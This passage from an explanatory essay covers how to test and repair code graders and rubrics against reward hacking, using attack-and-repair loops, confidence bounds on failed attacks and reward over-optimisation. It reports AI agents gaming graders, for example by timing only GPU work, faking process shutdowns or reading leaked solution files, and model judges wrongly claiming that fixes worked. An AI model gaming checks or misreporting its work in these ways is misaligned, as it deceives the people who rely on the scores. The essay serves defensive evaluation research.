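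Zhong and colleagues relaxed the final grader by showing the fixer one honest solution that failed and asking for the smallest edit that would let it pass. The pass rate for honest solutions recovered, and the rate for blind attacks stayed at 0%. The same change to the round 5 grader let 61% of blind attacks through, so at that point the excessive restrictions had been blocking them. The team scored every version of the grader on the same recorded submissions, so the 0% doesn't show how well the relaxed grader would block an attacker that could read it.

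Using a fresh solver doesn't guarantee that good work survives either. The June loop used one as its only check on 77 terminal tasks. The success rate of blind attacks fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, but honest attempts also succeeded less often, falling from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients, which guide its fitting, with a reference. The test stopped programs that falsely reported success, but it also rejected solvers that had changed the formula being optimised for legitimate reasons.

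A single fresh attempt is a small sample, since a patch that rejects half of all honest approaches still has an even chance of accepting it. On the October paper's 102 tasks, the honest success rate stayed within about two points of its original level for each of three models. The two papers used different tasks and models in the loop, so the extra checks may not account for all of the improvement.

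### Testing each new rule on good and bad work

Models often write repairs that don't work. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write tests to block known exploits of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Faults in a sample of such tests included wrong import paths and a check that required the opposite of what the documentation described.

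Asking another model whether a repair has worked is also unreliable. In one run, a model judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Across four runs, there were 61 cases in which the judge said that a test blocked an exploit and running the test could settle the matter:

- 31 tests accepted the reference solution and rejected the exploit, as they should.
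- 14 rejected the reference solution.
- 16 accepted both, so they blocked nothing.

Rajan advises running every new test on both the reference solution and the exploit, and treating an error or a skipped test as a failure. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long coding projects, did this during development with each check added after a successful attack.

A rule that bans only one exact exploit can still pass both of these tests. To check whether a repair fixes the underlying fault, the tester can withhold one or two variations of the exploit from the fixer and run them afterwards. For the sorting rule that checks only order, the fixer might see the empty list while the tester withholds [1, 42, 100].

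Even after careful manual repair, many tasks can remain exploitable. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version and found exploits that passed the tests for 23 of them. One task called for a security option that rejected untrusted arguments, and the exploit rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. Each of the 23 tasks now has an additional test that the reference solution passes and the exploit fails.

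### Letting a model rewrite its own rubric

A written rubric can also be repaired by the model it applies to, according to Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*. The method has four steps:

1. The model does the task under the faulty rubric.
2. It explains how its answer meets the rubric.
3. With the answer and the explanation in view, it rewrites the rubric.
4. It does the task again under the new rubric.

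The idea is that an answer that exploits the rubric, along with the model's justification for it, makes the fault easier to see.

Gallego tested this on creative writing. He added a few lines to each rubric saying that any text containing a particular word, such as "exorbitant", would get the top score. Five models did 48 tasks each. On average, 59% of their first answers contained the word, compared with 3.2% after they had rewritten the rubric. Simply telling the models not to exploit the rubric left the rate at about 42%. He describes the fall from 59% to 3.2% as a 92% reduction, which is roughly the average of the five models' separate reductions. Calculated from the two overall rates, the reduction is about 95%.

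A second experiment used two coding agents whose instruction file contained a similar trap, such as an instruction to always end a text with a question. Each agent had eight trials. They followed the trap in 11 of the 16 trials at first and in none after rewriting the file.

These results are weaker evidence of repair than they look. The inserted lines in the published writing example were marked as internal and not for release, and the model was then asked to write a version of the rubric for other models to use. It could have left the lines out just because they were confidential, without recognising a fault. Gallego also didn't test rewriting the rubric without exploiting it first, so the experiment can't show whether exploiting it first helped.

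He notes that real faults may be subtler than the ones he planted. The order-only sorting specification, for instance, is missing a rule, so a model can't fix it by deleting a suspicious line. The model that rewrites the rubric will also work to it, so it could make its own task easier. A specifier can check the new rubric as they would any other proposed patch.

### When to stop, and signs of a bad repair

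The October loop stops after at most 15 rounds. It stops sooner if an attacker fails three times in a row on the current grader, the loop has already accepted at least one repair, and no earlier attack on that version passed. The June loop is limited to ten rounds, not counting rounds spent copying shared defences. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the source from the attacker in the last two rounds, to test the finished grader under the conditions ordinary agents will face.

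The loop can stop while some attacks still work. In a KernelBench task on calculating averages, it made five repairs and stopped after three failed attacks. Opus 5 then found another attack, which was to do the calculation on the main processor and give the graphics processor only tiny operations. The grader timed only the graphics processor, so it reported a huge speed-up.

Sometimes the specifier should stop repairing because the grader can't observe what matters. One terminal task required a file to be securely overwritten several times before deletion, but the grader ran inside a container where it couldn't distinguish this from ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different evaluation setup. Wang and colleagues likewise report good results from repeated repair only on four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, where the share of exploitable tasks fell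 from nearly 100% to under 10%.

A growing list of special cases is a sign that the repairs are missing the cause. One task was to write a program that shuts down a group of worker processes, by force if necessary. An attacker faked the shutdown messages, so the fixer made the grader monitor the processes themselves. The attacker then altered a worker that resisted shutdown so that it exited without being forced, and later launched fake workers with the right names. Each time, the fixer added checks on how a real worker should look or behave. When the attacker produced replacement workers that behaved correctly, the fixer ran the submitted program under an account that couldn't modify the original workers. The next three attacks failed, as did three by Opus 5, and all three of Opus 5's honest attempts passed.

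Another sign is that the specification accepts fewer good solutions. Even a weak specifier can track this by running the same stored solutions after every repair. It helps to count each type of solution separately. In round 11 of the KernelBench run, an overall average would have hidden that most of Opus's honest programs failed.

The specifier should also question any requirement that nobody can explain. For KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues had the fixer write a short note with each repair, stating the attack the repair blocked, the honest behaviour it prevented, and the assumptions it relied on. A specifier who can't read the code can still ask for such a note and check whether the task instructions justify the requirement. If nobody can name the attack that a rule blocks, the tester can remove the rule and rerun the recorded attacks. If the attacks all still fail, the rule may be rejecting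 good work for no benefit.

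## How much confidence a search that finds nothing gives

Suppose an attacker makes n attempts on a specification and all of them fail. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out every value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the solution of

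(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failed attempts | 95% upper limit on the success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 49 | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The 95% is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit. It means that a rate above the limit would rarely produce so many failures. Someone with good reason to expect a weakness should stay more worried than the limit suggests.)

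Whether a limit of 1% is low enough depends on how many attempts come later. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 300 further attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, and 300 failed attempts can't rule out that rate. To be 95% confident that N later attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing any success, the tester needs about 58N failed attempts, or roughly 17,500 when N is 300. The 2,225 agent runs in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* cost about $2,500 in model fees, a little over a dollar each. At that price, 300 attempts on one task would cost about $340, and 17,500 would cost nearly $20,000.

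Calculating the limit requires knowing n. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on using language models to find security flaws, recommends reporting the number of runs and the cost of the failed ones along with the findings. These details matter even more when a search finds nothing.

The attempts must also be independent. If an attacker tries the same five ideas sixty times each, the tester learns very little about any others. Since p describes one attacker working in one way, the limit applies to later solvers only if they search the way the tester did.

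### What optimisation does to the bound

Suppose a solver generates 300 answers with the same model the tester used, then submits the one with the highest score. If 1% of the model's answers exploit a weakness, and exploits score higher than honest work, the submitted answer will be an exploit 95% of the time. With a pass-or-fail grader, the submitted answer is also likely to be an exploit when the task is so hard that honest answers almost never pass. Reinforcement learning increases the risk further, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more common in the next round of attempts.

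Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect on reward models trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model's answers to score well on these imperfect copies. As optimisation continued, true quality first rose and then fell.

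They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. Its unit here is the nat. Picking the best of n answers gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of 1,000 is about 6 nats away and the best of 60,000 about 10. With d as the square root of the divergence, the change in true quality was close to

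- d(α − βd) for picking the best of n answers;
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. By the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

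If the imperfect grader's scores were just true quality plus well-behaved random noise, quality would have kept rising, though more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise takes some other form or something besides noise is involved. Degenerate answers that are rare in ordinary samples but score very well would stop quality from rising with the score, and a tester who looked only at ordinary samples would seldom see them.

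Later work supports the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as persisting across reinforcement learning, those direct methods and selection among several answers.

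Current research asks how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks making the answers worse. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation therefore means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

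Failed attacks add confidence at a similarly slow rate. If a model shows some behaviour with probability p, making it show that behaviour every time, while changing nothing else, takes a divergence of ln(1/p). After 300 failures, an exploit could still occur 1% of the time, and making it occur every time takes 4.6 nats, less than picking the best of 1,000 answers. A thousand times as many failures would raise the figure only to 11.5 nats. The comparison is loose, because Aouad and colleagues studied learned scores rather than pass-or-fail rules, but it suggests that no practical number of failed attacks will protect a specification from heavy optimisation.

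### Planting weaknesses to test the searcher

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence if the tester knows how often the searcher misses weaknesses. The tester can estimate this by weakening a sound specification in, say, 20 different ways and running the searcher on each version. One version might drop the rule that a sorted list must keep its original items. If the searcher exploits 15 of the 20 weaknesses, it probably misses about a quarter of weaknesses like these. Even if it exploits all 20, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still about 14%.

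In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, the planted weakness is an extra folder containing the reference solution and the tests. Monitoring software records every time an agent opens or changes those files. A script can add the same trap to any other task in the same format.

Its published rates don't measure searching ability, because nobody told the agents to look for weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol used the planted files in 34.5% of runs under the ordinary instructions, and in 15.9% with an added warning to avoid any vulnerability. The warning wouldn't have made the model worse at finding the files. To measure how well an agent can find weaknesses this way, a tester must tell it to look for them.

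The results also depend on the kind of weakness the tester plants. The benchmark's developers ran four of their models on two other tests of cheating. Of the four, GLM-5.2 had used the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks have no honest solution. On the other test, EvilGenie, none of the four cheated in more than 2% of cases. These tests also measured inclination, but they give a reason not to assume that an attacker good at finding leaked files is also good at finding a missing rule.

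Testing a searcher with one planted weakness at a time can make it look more thorough than it is. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave language models files containing between one and nine known security flaws. In C files, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when there was one per file but only 39% when there were nine. The paper attributes this to models "giving up" after a few finds. A searcher that reports three weaknesses may have missed others, so the tester should repair those three and run the search again.

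Results on planted weaknesses may also not carry over to real ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, cautions that scores on reproduced or injected flaws do not show what a system can do on real software.

### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many weaknesses two searches have both missed. Ecologists use it to count animals such as fish. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

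Suppose one search finds 20 weaknesses, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second search found half of the 20 that the first had identified. If the searches are independent, it presumably found half of all the weaknesses, so there are about 30. In general,

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found and m is the number found by both. The two searches found 25 different weaknesses between them, which leaves about five undiscovered.

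*DafnyCert* provides figures for checking the estimation method against a known answer. It reports two runs of its tool on the same 491 Dafny methods, one with all the tool's mutation operators and one with a selected set of 12. One run proved 402 specifications weak and the other 381, with 377 in common. The estimated total is 402 × 381 ÷ 377, or about 406. Together the two runs found 406 different weak specifications, so the estimate suggests that they missed none. In fact 431 were weak, so they missed 25.

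The estimate was too low because the two runs were not independent. Both mutated the same programs and generated inputs in the same way, so the same specifications were usually hard for both.

Even searches that don't influence each other have this problem if some weaknesses are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 50 easy weaknesses, which each search finds 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, two searches will find 50 weaknesses each, with 41 found by both. The formula then gives a total of 61, although there are 100. Most of the overlap consists of easy weaknesses, so the searches look more complete than they are.

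Using very different searchers helps, such as a constraint solver and a person who knows the field. But if they specialise too much, their findings overlap less and the estimate becomes too high. Overlap is low in software security, for example. *SoK* cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) each year. Such a low rate is a reason to suspect that many more remain.

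If both searches find nothing, the capture-recapture formula becomes zero divided by zero. The method is therefore useful during early rounds of repair, or across a large collection of specifications, but not for a single specification whose final round of searches found nothing.

### Learning from the kinds of failure

A search that finds nothing still produces a record of what it tried. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) used such records to estimate the remaining risk in fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He treats each input as an animal and each kind of program behaviour, such as a path through the code, as a species. The number of species seen only once or twice helps to estimate how many have not been seen.

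The same method could be applied to attacks. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the framework as independent of the programming language, the testing goal and the way the tests are generated. Suppose a tester sorts 300 failed attacks by the method used and the check that stopped them, and finds 12 kinds. Six kinds occurred once, three occurred twice, and the rest were common. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack will be a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of attempts:

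6 ÷ 300 = 2%.

A successful attack would also be a new kind, so the 2% includes the chance of a success. Another standard estimator gives about 6² ÷ (2 × 3) = 6 unseen kinds.

Suppose instead that all 300 attacks had belonged to three common kinds. The estimated chance of a new kind would be zero, and more runs of that attacker would probably repeat what it had already done. The simple bound is 1% in both cases, so the tester can't use it to decide whether to keep running the same attacker or change it.

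Böhme tested the estimators by running AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. AFL learns from earlier inputs, which violates the assumption of independent samples, but the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the runs got longer. Language-model attackers make far fewer attempts, and sorting those attempts into kinds takes more judgement than recording a path through a program.

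Böhme's estimates cover only faults within the fuzzer's search space. If an attacker never considers tampering with the clock that times its program, its failed attempts cannot show that the clock is exposed.

### Weaker testers and stronger attackers

A weak specifier may have to test a specification with today's models and then rely on it when stronger ones arrive. Two of the papers on attack-and-repair loops studied this situation by running the loop with a weaker model and then attacking the finished graders with stronger ones.

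In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash in the loop. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attack one KernelBench task 49 times each without seeing the grader. The table shows how often they succeeded against graders from different versions of the loop. "Shared repairs" means fixes spread between tasks.

| Version of the loop | When it stopped | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
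|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | – | 76% | 61% |
| Blind attacker, no shared repairs | Round 2 | 20% | 61% |
| Blind attacker, shared repairs | Round 5 | 0% | 6% |
| Attacker reads the grader, no shared repairs | Round 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker reads the grader, shared repairs | Still finding attacks at round 14 | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows that a failed search by a weak tester can give little assurance. The loop stopped when Gemini 3 Flash could find no more attacks, yet Opus succeeded as often as it had before any repairs. The loop normally stops after three failures in a row, which rule out only success rates above 63%, and that limit applied to Flash rather than Opus.

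Source access changed the result. When a weak attacker could read the grader, it found enough exploits for the repairs to stop both stronger models. Each stronger model failed in all 49 attempts, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at 5.9%. The same loop of attack and repair was less effective on 77 terminal tasks, where the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 39% to 17%. When Gemini was given descriptions of published exploits to copy, its rate on those tasks fell only from 50% to 39%. Zhong and colleagues say that people had discovered those exploits through creative leaps that agents currently miss.

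They also argue that a weak tester matters less if the attacker and the later solver belong to the same generation of models, because the two will tend to find the same attacks. This is reasonable for a grader used to train a similar model, as long as someone keeps updating the attacker. It doesn't justify confidence in a specification that must remain in use after newer models replace the ones that tested it.

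The October 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues covered 310 tasks. Before any repairs, Claude Opus 5 could exploit 295 of them without seeing the grader. After repairs by weaker models, it failed in all three attempts to exploit 201 of those 295.

For any one of those 201 tasks, three failures leave an upper limit of 63% on how often Opus could exploit it. If Opus could exploit a task 30% of the time, it would still fail all three attempts about a third of the time. The 603 failures can't be pooled to give a limit of 0.5%, because the 201 tasks were selected for having no successes. The published rates also give a small reason not to rely on three failures. Opus had failed all three times on 15 of the original graders, and the rates imply that it succeeded on two of those tasks after the repairs.

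Letting Opus read the repaired graders gives a stronger test. The number of tasks it exploited at least once in three attempts follows from the published percentages:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Exploited without seeing the grader | Exploited after reading the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 102 | 18 | 73 |
| SETA | 155 | 78 | 134 |
| KernelBench | 53 | 0 | 47 |
| Total | 310 | 96 | 254 |

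Only 109 of the 310 tasks are outside the group of 201. Even if Opus exploited all 109 after reading the grader, its other 145 successes must come from the 201. So at least 72% of the graders that withstood three blind attacks had a weakness that the same model could exploit.

The contrast is sharpest on KernelBench, where Opus failed in all 159 blind attempts but succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could read the grader. The blind failures put an upper limit of 1.9% on its success rate, but only for blind attempts like those. Keeping the grader secret may be enough for a single evaluation, but a model in training receives a score for every attempt and can gradually learn what the grader rewards.

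Repairs by weaker models did make attacks harder. When attackers could read the grader, the success rates of all three stronger models tested fell by 14 to 43 percentage points on all three benchmarks. On the terminal tasks, Opus's rate was 72.9% after five rounds of repair, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. When the loop ended, the rate was still high and falling only slowly.

### Proving that only one output can pass

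A proof gives stronger assurance than failed attempts because it covers every input and output, including those no attacker has tried. *DafnyCert* calls its version a certificate of strength, which contains the proof described earlier that the rules never accept two different outputs for the same input. A program that Dafny has already verified against the same rules shows that they accept at least one. The rules therefore accept exactly one output for each input, and no solver can find another.

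Such a certificate is available only under certain conditions:

- The rules are in a formal language that a proof checker can handle, which excludes rubrics and most test suites.
- A program that provably satisfies the rules already exists, and it always returns the same output for the same input.
- The rules really do allow only one output.
- Someone or some tool can find the proof.

The tool automatically certified 515 of the study's 587 strong specifications, typically in a few seconds, and the other 72 needed extra proof steps. The researchers had already left out 2,612 methods because Dafny couldn't verify the programs themselves.

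The guarantee also depends on Dafny and on the small program that validates certificates. The validator rejects proofs that rely on unproved assumptions and tests for vacuous specifications. That test can miss a vacuous specification, so the researchers assume that the preconditions of certified specifications can be met.

Even when a specification is certified as strong, the one output it accepts may be wrong, because the proof uses only the rules. For example, human reviewers had labelled one specification in the Dafny-Synthesis collection as weak, but the study's tool certified it as strong. The researchers inspected it and found that both judgements were correct in their own terms, because the rules allowed exactly one behaviour, but it wasn't the one in the task description.

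The certificate makes known answers more useful. If the rules allow only one output for an input, and the right output passes, every wrong output for that input fails. Suppose a specifier takes 300 inputs at random from real use, obtains the right output for each, and finds that all 300 pass. The bound now applies to inputs instead of attacks, so with 95% confidence, the only output the rules allow is wrong for at most about 1% of such inputs. A stronger solver can't raise that figure by searching harder, because only one output passes for each input. The figure can rise if the inputs change, or if the solver can choose which ones it receives.
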